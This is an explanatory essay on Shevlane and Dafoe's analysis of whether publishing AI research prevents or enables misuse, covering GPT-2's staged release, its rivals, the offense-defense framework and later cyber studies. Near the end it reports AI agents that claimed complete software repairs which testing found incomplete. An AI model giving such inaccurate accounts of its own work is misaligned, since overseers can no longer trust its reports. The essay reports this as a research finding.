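# Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse

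## What dispute about publishing AI research did the paper address?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research that people could misuse does more to prevent misuse or to enable it. They argued that the answer varies by field, and tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will enable misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They also argued that AI researchers had adopted a more reassuring answer from computer security without checking that it applies to AI.

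Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student in law at Oxford, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist there, both belonged to the university's Centre for the Governance of AI. They took up a problem that is older than AI. A published description of a weakness or a technique reaches people who want to exploit it as well as people who want to guard against it. People who find flaws in software usually publish them after warning the software's maker. Researchers in biosecurity, cryptography and nuclear security are more cautious, and argue more about what to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe define the security value of disclosure as the harm from misuse that a publication prevents minus the harm from misuse that it enables.

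### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that learned to predict the next word of a text and could therefore continue any passage a user gave it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and had learned from 8 million web pages. Its output was far more coherent than the field was used to.

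AI researchers normally publish their model's weights online along with the paper, and anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. OpenAI departed from this practice when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, abusive posts and spam, or to impersonate others online. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

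The name "staged release" came three months later, in May 2019, when OpenAI explained that it would publish a family of models gradually, smaller ones first, and use the intervals to see what people did with them. It released a second version of GPT-2 that month, a third in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside groups studied GPT-2 under agreement with OpenAI. They examined how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and how to detect its output.

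OpenAI did not expect secrecy to last. It conceded in its February post that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time for discussion. In his later doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane quotes a senior member of OpenAI who described the decision as partly symbolic. This person reasoned that if the field did not start changing its publication habits while the stakes were low, it would not be ready when they were high.

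### How disclosure works for a software flaw

OpenAI borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure," which generally refers to a way of reporting software flaws that many now call coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw that an intruder could exploit first tells the software's maker privately, sometimes through one of the coordinating bodies that Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) mention in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, such as a computer emergency response team. The maker then writes and sends out a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The researcher tells the public only after there has been time for the repair.

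Shevlane and Dafoe give several reasons why disclosing software flaws usually favors defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Patches also spread easily, because installed programs often update themselves over the internet and a repaired website protects all its visitors at once. Attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, since finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Keeping the flaw secret would therefore do little to stop them, and it would leave defenders without information they could act on. The argument is strongest when disclosure comes after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch, and Shevlane and Dafoe endorse that version of it.

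OpenAI borrowed the idea of delaying publication from computer security, where the delay normally ends when the software maker finishes a patch. The idea fit GPT-2 poorly because there was no software maker to warn and no patch to wait for. OpenAI had to judge for itself when the next version was safe enough to release. For the May release, it considered factors including how easily people could generate coherent text with each size of model, how soon others would publish something similar, and whether anyone was visibly misusing the versions already out.

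### The replies: Grover, CTRL and OpenGPT-2

OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security but reached the opposite conclusion. Advocates of disclosure in that field have long relied on the premises that attackers will get the knowledge anyway, that defenders need to study an attack to stop it, and that secrecy, which they usually deride as "security through obscurity", is poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe found that three projects that followed GPT-2 relied on these premises.

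The first was Grover, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published in late May 2019. They built it to write fake news because they thought defenders should imitate the adversary. A user could steer it with a headline and a web address. The team published the training code, the smaller generators and a set of detectors, but at first gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked. More than 30 research teams had it when lead author Rowan Zellers defended the policy in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. The team released the largest generator to everyone in September.

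All three premises appear in Zellers's defense. The largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could afford a bigger model and would not need this one. Computer security researchers study the attacks that adversaries might use, a practice known as threat modeling. Zellers argued that researchers studying machine-written disinformation needed the weights for the same purpose, especially because a generator could be turned into a detector. Withholding prototypes might therefore make the threat worse. Zellers also argued that Grover was too weak and too hard to direct to do much damage yet. These claims are in slight tension, because if the main danger comes from larger models that adversaries will train themselves, studying Grover helps only as far as its lessons apply to those models. Zellers also did not advocate releasing everything at once, and called for community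 norms that would discourage people from publishing attacks before there were defenses against them, which is close to the spirit of coordinated disclosure.

Salesforce, a business software company, went further in September 2019. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) described a model of 1.63 billion parameters, slightly larger than GPT-2, and the company put the full weights online immediately. Richard Socher, its chief scientist, had first criticized OpenAI on the ground that such models were not dangerous. In justifying CTRL's release, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that they were a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, which Shevlane and Dafoe attribute to Socher, argues that, as in "information security research", these tools have to be accessible so that researchers can expose malicious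 uses and guard against them.

That is the second premise, that defenders need to study the attack, and the security case depends almost entirely on it. CTRL also removed a reassurance offered by some critics of OpenAI, who had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be of much use to a propagandist. CTRL's users could specify the style of the text with a keyword, and Shevlane notes that one available style was that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

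The Brown University replication tested the first premise in practice. On 22 August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no experience in language modeling, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to replicate. They reasoned that if two students could do it, many other people could too, and that withholding the model mainly kept it from those who wanted to build defenses. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who disclose software flaws often wait only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several months. MIT Technology Review reported Cohen's view that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

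By the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the students' copy was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. It is less clear what this proves about attackers. The students put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied free. According to Shevlane, they used some $500,000 worth over ten attempts, though the first attempt was the best and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. A government could easily afford that, but it would be a fair sum for someone acting alone. The students had also adapted their code from Grover's, so GPT-2 was easier for them to replicate partly because an earlier team had decided to publish. That team had defended its decision partly on the ground that replication was easy.

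OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, but said it was finishing the staged release to give the field a complete test case. It also said that the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output, and critics had made a similar argument for releasing them. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. For roughly four to seven months, nobody with bad intentions could simply download a model of that quality, and several companies with similar models held theirs back. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. The newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarized OpenAI's August 2019 report, which found no malicious use of the versions then available. That result would be expected if the staging worked, but also if the model had never been much of a threat.

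### The wider disagreement

Most people in this dispute disagreed about more than one thing. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced the dispute to three kinds of belief. People disagreed about the risks, which include both misuse and the concentration of AI in a few wealthy groups. They disagreed about efficacy, meaning whether withholding research does anything to stop a determined attacker. They also disagreed about future needs. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to practice restraint now, even on a model that does not require it. OpenAI relied heavily on that last belief, while the Brown students argued almost entirely about efficacy, so the two sides could both be right about GPT-2 and still disagree about what OpenAI should have done.

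All sides drew on examples from computer security when discussing whether withholding research works. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that delaying disclosure in that field gives people time to build defenses, which supports OpenAI's position. In their companion paper, they recorded the view that public information makes defense easier, along with the counterexample that spam filters allegedly still depend on keeping their workings secret.

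Shevlane and Dafoe said that the critics' premises often hold for software because of particular facts about software, and that anyone who applies them to AI has to show that similar facts are true of AI.

### From weapons to knowledge

To make that comparison, Shevlane and Dafoe took the concept of the offense-defense balance from international relations. The balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of defending against them, a definition they quote from a 2019 article by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe. They also cite Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Scholars have asked how particular technologies, such as the machine gun or cyber-weapons, shift the balance.

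Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders, given the situation both are already in. The situation matters because a precise description of a software flaw is mostly useful to intruders the day before a patch exists, while a month later the same description is mostly useful to everyone else. For the same reason, establishing that GPT-2 could write propaganda is not enough to decide whether to publish it. That decision also requires knowing who would learn something new from the publication and what they could then do.

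Shevlane and Dafoe build on two earlier works about when openness improves security. The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted open source software with military affairs in his 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He argued that public code helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and news of a flaw prompts programmers to fix it. An army that published the location of its land mines would get no similar benefit, because outsiders have little to teach it. In their 2010 article *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel considered governments that hold information useful to terrorists, such as the weak points of commercial nuclear power plants. They concluded that the effect of publishing depends on how likely the terrorists are to have the information already, and on how well the government can use openness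 to find and fix weaknesses.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework includes both of those conditions. In the earlier cases, though, disclosure concerns a weakness that someone close at hand can fix. Programmers can fix their code, and a government can order repairs to a power plant. But a laboratory that publishes a text generator has no such control over the newspapers, review sites and readers that the generator might be used to deceive.

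### What the paper leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly limit their analysis to direct, intentional misuse. They set aside careless use and unsafe defects, although an appendix suggests that similar reasoning would apply, and they do not address structural effects of spreading technology, such as military instability or unemployment. They also leave out the benefits of open science other than security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian involvement in research. A paper could therefore deserve publication even if publishing it harms security overall, because its other benefits outweigh that harm. They intend the framework as one input to a decision about publishing and warn against relying on it alone.

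## How does the paper judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe judge the security value of a disclosure by listing the factors that determine how much attackers and defenders each gain from it. They measure both gains relative to what would happen if the research stayed unpublished, so knowledge that either side would have acquired anyway does not count.

### What attackers gain

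Publication does not help attackers who would have acquired the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might make the discovery themselves, depending on whether they have the expertise and resources. In some fields, everyone capable of the discovery belongs to a community that would not misuse it, while in others, potential attackers are among the best in the world at making such discoveries. Attackers may also share what they find, so one discovery can reach many of them.

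An attacker who doesn't already have the knowledge in a publication gains from it only if they can use it, which depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity. Attackers have to notice the research and understand it, and it has to be sufficient for their purpose. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a large investment and much more knowledge. Even research meant for defense can help attackers, since they can learn what to avoid from a description of a detection system. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, and it also applies when an account of an attack helps someone design a defense.

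Together these factors imply that publication matters most to people of middling ability, because the least capable cannot use the result and the most capable would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and its boundaries depend on the knowledge in question. In what they call the Einstein case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so the zone extends upward to include very capable attackers. The zone extends downward to include unskilled attackers when the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, as with ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after hackers' slang for people who run attacks that others have written.

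An AI publication can contain several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to people who can use it but couldn't easily produce it themselves. A new scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had not quite reached it. Code matters more to less capable groups, because a strong team could reconstruct it from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training, especially when it takes a lot of computing power. The Brown students could do without OpenAI's weights partly because Google gave them free computing power, but someone with no computing budget would have needed the weights.

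Researchers can change who benefits by changing what they release. They can publish the insight but withhold the code, put extra work into defensive tools and publish those, or circulate some material only among scientists. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing these options instead of treating publication as a yes-or-no choice. They add that withholding code is only a partial barrier, since the paper often prompts others to do the work that makes the method easy to use.

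### What defenders gain

Counterfactual possession and absorption capacity apply to defenders as well. A publication helps them little if they could easily have reached its insight themselves or already know about the danger it describes. Warning them about a particular flaw is valuable when a system has many hidden flaws, but a warning adds nothing when a technology has a single, obvious misuse.

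Three further factors apply only to defenders. One is how many more people or organizations will work on a solution once they learn of the problem. Academic incentives may keep that number down, according to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026). An attack paper makes a simple and compelling claim, that a trusted system rests on a false assumption. A defense paper usually has to claim that a method withstands every attack its inventors tried. That claim is harder to validate, and the next attack may overturn it. If academic incentives do favor attack papers, some of the attention that a published attack attracts will go into further attacks.

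Another factor is whether an effective solution exists. That depends on whether the weakness is fundamental to the system or superficial, whether detecting the attack is possible and enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack is powerful enough to overwhelm any defense. The remaining factor is how hard it is to spread the solution. Some remedies, unlike a software update, require millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits.

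For defenders to benefit from a publication, somebody has to learn of the problem, work on it and find a remedy, and then the people at risk have to adopt it. A failure at any step can cancel most of the benefit. A flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website because it could do more harm, but the size of the potential harm does not determine which side gains more.

### A numerical illustration

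This example is not from the paper. Suppose U attackers would find a method on their own, G more would gain it from a publication, and each does one unit of harm. G is roughly the number of attackers in the Goldilocks zone. Suppose publication also lets defenders block a share d of the harm, none of which they could block before.

Without publication, U attackers do U units of harm. With publication, G newcomers join them and defenders block a share d of the total harm, which leaves (U + G)(1 − d). Publication reduces harm when this is less than U, or d > G/(U + G). This means the share of harm that defenders can block must exceed the newcomers' share of all attackers.

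| | U | G | Break-even value of d | Actual d | Harm without publication | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 40 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.9 | 40 | 7 |
| Voice cloning | 10 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 10 | 56 |

Both cases end with 70 attackers, but they differ in how many of the 70 needed the publication and in how much of the harm defenders can block. Either difference can be enough to reverse the result. If 60 people could already clone voices and only 10 needed help, the break-even value would fall to 0.14. A defense that blocked 20% of the harm would then narrowly justify publishing, because harm would fall from 60 to 56.

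The result also depends heavily on the assumption that defenders could do nothing beforehand. If the software's maker already knew about the flaw and would have blocked 90% of the harm anyway, the harm would be 4 without publication and 7 with it.

The arithmetic counts all attackers equally, although a government can do far more harm than a petty fraudster. It also leaves out timing. Attackers may strike before a defense is ready, which is the reason for coordinated disclosure. Attackers also adapt, so d may decline over time. Publishing only part of a result would change G and d together.

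### Deciding as a whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They exclude two arguments that researchers often use to defend a risky publication, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that it adds little to the existing literature. Both are claims about counterfactual possession, which is whether people would get the knowledge without the publication.

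They state this rule without arguing for it at length, but the voice-cloning numbers show why someone might accept it. Suppose two laboratories have the same method, and a paper from either would equip all 60 newcomers. The harm is 56 if one or both publish, and 10 if neither does. If both publish, each can truthfully say that its own paper made no difference. So if everyone in a field judges each paper separately, they can end up with an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

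The rule has a weakness. With the same numbers, a laboratory that holds back while the other publishes prevents no harm and gives up whatever it would have gained from publishing. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, met a similar difficulty with its policy on catastrophic risks, which covers developing and deploying models rather than publishing research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version it released in February 2026 separates the measures it will take whatever others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

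Another argument for deciding collectively concerns errors of judgment. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step that affects them all. If each acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is optimal, because one agent who overestimates the benefits is enough. Their opening example is a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* replies that rational agents would not act so naively. A scientist who knows that her choice matters only if all her colleagues hold back should treat their restraint as a reason for doubt. The essay concedes, though, that even rational agents do far better with a procedure such as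 a majority vote.

This is a problem for Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, because each researcher who asks what the whole field should do still answers alone, and the most optimistic one may sincerely want everyone to publish. The rule therefore can't replace a collective decision, although it does remove a bad excuse.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a line of research by the family of models and methods likely to grow out of it, not just by the individual paper. Work on image generation, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Critics who found GPT-2 too hard to steer were judging only that model, and Grover and CTRL, which were easier to steer, soon followed. "AI" as a whole is too broad a category, however, because a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that impersonates people on dating apps may differ greatly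 in how much they help attackers or defenders. Following this advice is hard because researchers must predict where their work will lead.

### Five fields compared

Shevlane and Dafoe apply the framework to several fields to show how much the answer varies. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders, mainly because the flaws can be fixed cheaply and completely, but also because attackers are likely to find them anyway. For research on making dangerous pathogens, the answer depends mainly on whether an effective treatment or vaccine is possible. Publication can do little to protect people from a virus like HIV, which still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. The case for publishing would be stronger if scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time.

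Defenders also lack a cheap and effective countermeasure against drones that disrupt airports or attack oil facilities. They cannot simply block a drone's path, because it can strike many points on a large site and reach each one by many routes.

Uranium enrichment is the clearest case against publication. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing such research in the 1960s would have increased the ability of countries like India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. No adequate defense against a nuclear bomb exists, and knowing how to make one is of little help in developing the minor protections that are available. A centrifuge blueprint would not help anyone build a better bunker, although basic facts about blast and fallout would. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge in a footnote that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.

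Shevlane and Dafoe use master-key locks as an example of a problem whose remedy is expensive to spread. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, described how anyone with the key to one lock in a building could make the master key that opens them all. He needed a metal file, fewer than ten blank keys and typically fewer than fifty tries at the lock. He knew of no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this would be expensive, because master keys are useful and somebody would have to change the locks by hand all over the world.

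Blaze's account makes the case less clear-cut. He first told locksmiths, police and security specialists privately, and went public after seeing evidence that the method was circulating underground. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, an essay he wrote the same month, he described angry letters from locksmiths, most of whom complained both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. He had been told that the industry had known about it for more than fifty years. Customers did not know, and they kept buying vulnerable locks while more resistant designs failed in the market.

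Many attackers already knew the method and many defenders did not, which under the framework favors publication even if the available defenses were weak. But the attack took very little skill, which makes it close to a script-kiddie case. The New York Times also put the story on the front page of its business section, so publication may have taught the method to many people. The balance depends on how many burglars already knew it, how many others learned it from the news, and how many building owners responded, and neither Blaze nor Shevlane and Dafoe had those figures.

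### Can anyone measure the factors?

Shevlane and Dafoe provide no scale for any factor in their framework and no way to weigh one factor against another, leaving both to later policy work. Two careful people could therefore apply every factor to the same paper and reach opposite conclusions.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader worried that published frameworks for analyzing risk lead people to tick boxes and cover themselves instead of thinking afresh about a new threat. Another replied that this framework reads more like a way of organizing one's thoughts, and might prompt thinking by giving people somewhere to start on a very vague problem. They added that even a crude checklist could be an improvement where researchers have little incentive to think about risk at all. The second reader's description of the framework seems right, because its factors are too open-ended to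 tick off, but this also limits how much it helps someone who has to make a decision.

Later work has tried to make such judgments more systematic. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the influences on whether an AI system does more to harm or to protect society into six groups:

- the system's raw capabilities
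- who can access it
- how easily people can adapt it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the political and social setting

Shevlane and Dafoe considered the example of AI-generated disinformation and found, under several headings, that the same property helps both attackers and defenders. For instance, a model with deep medical knowledge can write more convincing falsehoods about health and also catch subtle ones. They assigned no weights or scores, and left measurable indicators to future research. Their taxonomy lists more considerations, but it also lacks weights, scores and measurable indicators.

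*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) did produce numbers, but only for software flaws. It models a laboratory deciding how long to let defenders use a new AI model before attackers can. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backward from a patch that defenders have shipped. Each step has a weekly chance of success, which is higher with a better AI model.

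When attackers and defenders always had the same model, moving from GPT-4o (2024) to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview (2026) raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed defenders' losses. Those losses fell by more than a quarter when defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers were one model behind. When there were two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks.

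That length is an estimate. Landolt and colleagues took the speed at which patches reach users from industry data, but the chances of success came from five simulated security experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1. The laboratory's cost of delay had no public source, so they tried a range of values. The finding that some head start is best was more robust, holding in 80% to 95% of simulations when they varied the experts' estimates. But it assumes a weakness that defenders can patch, so it doesn't help with a case like voice cloning.

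*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds more directly on Shevlane and Dafoe and expresses counterfactual possession as a rate. Suppose a group that lacks a model finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that group, immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to its expected capability at that date. The gain is largest for groups that could make good use of the model but are slow to find a substitute, which corresponds to the Goldilocks zone. If attackers have a rate of 0.2, defenders have a rate of 1.5, and q is 1 for both, release adds 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability after a year and only 0.22 to the defenders'. If the rates were swapped, defenders would gain 0.82 and attackers 0.22.

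Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore what others will publish, a rule that suits a field able to act together. Commey counts releases by competitors and foreign laboratories among the substitutes, so his calculation suits a laboratory that has to take its rivals' behavior as given.

Commey also compared four release policies, from tightly controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best in some of them. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases when he kept the assumptions within narrow ranges and in 32% when he widened them, so the ranking depended heavily on his choice of ranges. He calls his inputs illustrative and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers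 could act only after a public release and how much harm they would do.

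## Is AI misuse harder to defend against than a software flaw?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is usually harder to defend against than a software flaw, so publishing AI research does less to protect people than publishing software flaws. They tentatively conclude that the security value of publication in AI will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They are more confident that, at the least, the security value of publication appears lower in AI than in computer security. This comparison could be true even if most AI publications improved security, and it could become false if software became harder to defend while AI stayed the same.

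### Social habits as weak points

Shevlane and Dafoe expect affordable defenses to be scarcer for AI because AI automates things that normally take human intelligence, such as speaking, writing or playing poker. A program can therefore take a person's place wherever people interact remotely, including on the phone, by email and on social media. Criminals often exploit ordinary social habits in these interactions, and such habits are much harder to change at scale than code.

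Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a fraud reported in 2019, in which criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. This habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and no update can remove it. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that warning the public about fake content is enough, because constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information too.

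Companies have more options than this example suggests. They can keep the habit but stop relying on it for payments, for instance by having a second person approve large transfers. That costs little and works no matter how good the imitation is. But organizations are slow to adopt even cheap protections. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

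Few households have any payment procedures to tighten. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of security research on language technology, cites a 2022 newspaper report about a couple in Regina, Canada, who nearly lost $9,400 to what may have been an AI imitation of a voice.

AI persuasion also exploits a habit worth keeping, people's willingness to listen to arguments. A rule could require chatbots to identify themselves, but knowing that an argument came from a chatbot does not rebut it, and a propagandist could ignore the rule.

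### Detecting AI output

Many researchers hope that software will detect AI-generated fakes. A model that generates text can also help detect generated text, which was part of the case for releasing Grover's weights. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this is a benefit of publication but doubt that it is large.

An attacker can run generated articles through a detector and discard the ones it catches. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the Grover team found that the articles left after this filtering were harder to detect, though the detector improved again if it had many of them to learn from. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the result as a reason not to make detectors freely available. It also suggests that a company that keeps retraining a private detector will do better than someone who downloads one and never updates it.

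Researchers disagree about whether publishing a defense can help attackers. Among the papers that Lent and colleagues audited, one team called its defense impossible to misuse, while another warned that attackers could study its defense to get around it. The Grover result supports that warning.

Even an accurate detector can be impractical. To catch the fake chief executive, somebody would have had to monitor phone calls, which is intrusive, takes a lot of computing power and flags some innocent conversations. False alarms are a bigger problem than a detector's accuracy suggests, because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose that 100 calls in a million are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls. It would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The detector would be far more useful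 to a bank that applied it only to calls requesting large payments, where fakes are probably a larger share.

### Who could make the discovery anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe's remaining argument concerns counterfactual possession, which is whether someone would acquire the knowledge even if it weren't published. The defenders of online platforms are often large technology companies. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on countering misuse, so it is among the groups most likely to reach a new insight independently. Publishing that insight would therefore do little to help such a company defend its platform.

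Many attackers have neither the researchers nor the computing power. A government running a disinformation campaign might have both, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. They add that many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the AI research community could have come up with its idea themselves.

This argument and the one about social habits will rarely both apply at full strength to the same case. This one is strongest when the defender is a single large company, which might have made the discovery itself. But such a company can also change its platform for all its users at once, which makes the misuse more like a software flaw. In voice fraud, the defenders include small firms and families who would never have made the discovery themselves, so a publication might at least alert them.

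AI might eventually supply the ideas that attackers lack, and it probably already helps them use what others publish. A coding agent can help someone turn a paper into working software they could not have written alone, which extends the Goldilocks zone to less skilled attackers. Publishing an idea but withholding the code would then protect people less than it did in 2020.

### Does disclosure still favor defenders in software?

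The comparison between AI and software also depends on how well software defense works, which AI has changed since 2020. When Shevlane and Dafoe argued for disclosing software flaws, they assumed that attackers would probably find a flaw anyway, that its maker could fix it quickly and completely, and that the fix would spread easily.

The assumption that attackers will find flaws anyway looks stronger than before. *CVEs Spike After Mythos Release*, an ethical.institute newsletter item, reports that 21 major organizations published about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI. That is more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. If defenders can find flaws at that rate, attackers with similar models can too, so keeping a flaw secret achieves less.

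According to the newsletter, Anthropic said that about 50 partners in a related project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying them, disclosing them, and writing and installing patches.

AI can write patches too, but it is not always as good at repair as at attack. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents in five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix, so the agents could not simply look up the answer. Agents tried either to exploit a flaw or to repair it without breaking the program, and fixed tests scored each attempt from 0 to 1. Across seven agent systems, the results depended on the software:

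| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, but that difference could be due to chance.

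Some repairs stopped the original attack but left the software open to others. In 92 of 524 tests where the original exploit no longer worked, at least one other exploit succeeded, though some of these tests ran before the defending agent had finished its work. In a separate contest, the attacking agent could read each repair before responding, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. This overstates its success, because it also won a round when the repair broke the program. The agents also judged their own work poorly. In 9 of the 12 cases where an agent reported a complete repair of a nonpublic flaw, the repair received less than full marks in testing.

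These results make it unsafe to assume that AI will produce complete patches as fast as it finds flaws, but they do not prove that attack is generally easier than repair. The researchers chose software they knew well and scored attack and repair by different criteria. They also tested agents working alone, whereas a software maker has engineers who can correct a bad patch.

A stronger defense is formal verification, or proving that a program cannot fail in a particular way. Murphy and Stone note a common argument that AI will make this possible for all software, and accept that it may for some well-equipped companies.

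A proof that software has a certain property rules out every violation of that property, including by attacks nobody has thought of, but it doesn't protect against anything else. No equivalent proof exists to protect people who habitually trust a familiar voice. If proofs about software become common, they will widen the gap Shevlane and Dafoe described between defending against software flaws and defending against AI misuse.

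Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption that patches spread easily holds for programs that update themselves, but many organizations depend on old or custom-made software and have few security staff. In the UK survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Yet attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure, according to a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, cited by Lent and colleagues.

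Murphy and Stone argue that poorly defended organizations have been safe mainly because the few skilled attackers have more potential victims than they can handle. AI reduces the labor an attack requires, so smaller targets become worth attacking. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner.

Murphy and Stone contrast this with the 2019 article by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides invest little, the defender has probably missed any flaw that the attacker finds. As investment grows, the defender can eventually find nearly all the flaws, because a fixed system has a limited number of them. Murphy and Stone reply that many organizations never invest enough to reach the stage where extra investment helps defenders.

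Disclosing a flaw after it is patched therefore still helps people whose software updates promptly, but it exposes those who are slow to update, and AI makes that exposure more dangerous. It is hard to say which effect is larger overall. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about the character of cyber conflict. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these and weaken others, and that there is no single answer to which side it favors.

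### Is computer security a good model for AI?

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that AI researchers have much to learn from computer security's experience with openness. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it creates false confidence and keeps out people who would have found the system's faults.

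Shevlane and Dafoe give an example of a weakness with no complete fix. Companies and public bodies used to publish supposedly anonymous records, such as Netflix viewing histories and census data. Around the 2000s, researchers showed that they could identify people in such data. Nobody has since found a perfect method of anonymization, but organizations now seem less willing to publish data that would cause harm if someone identified the people in it.

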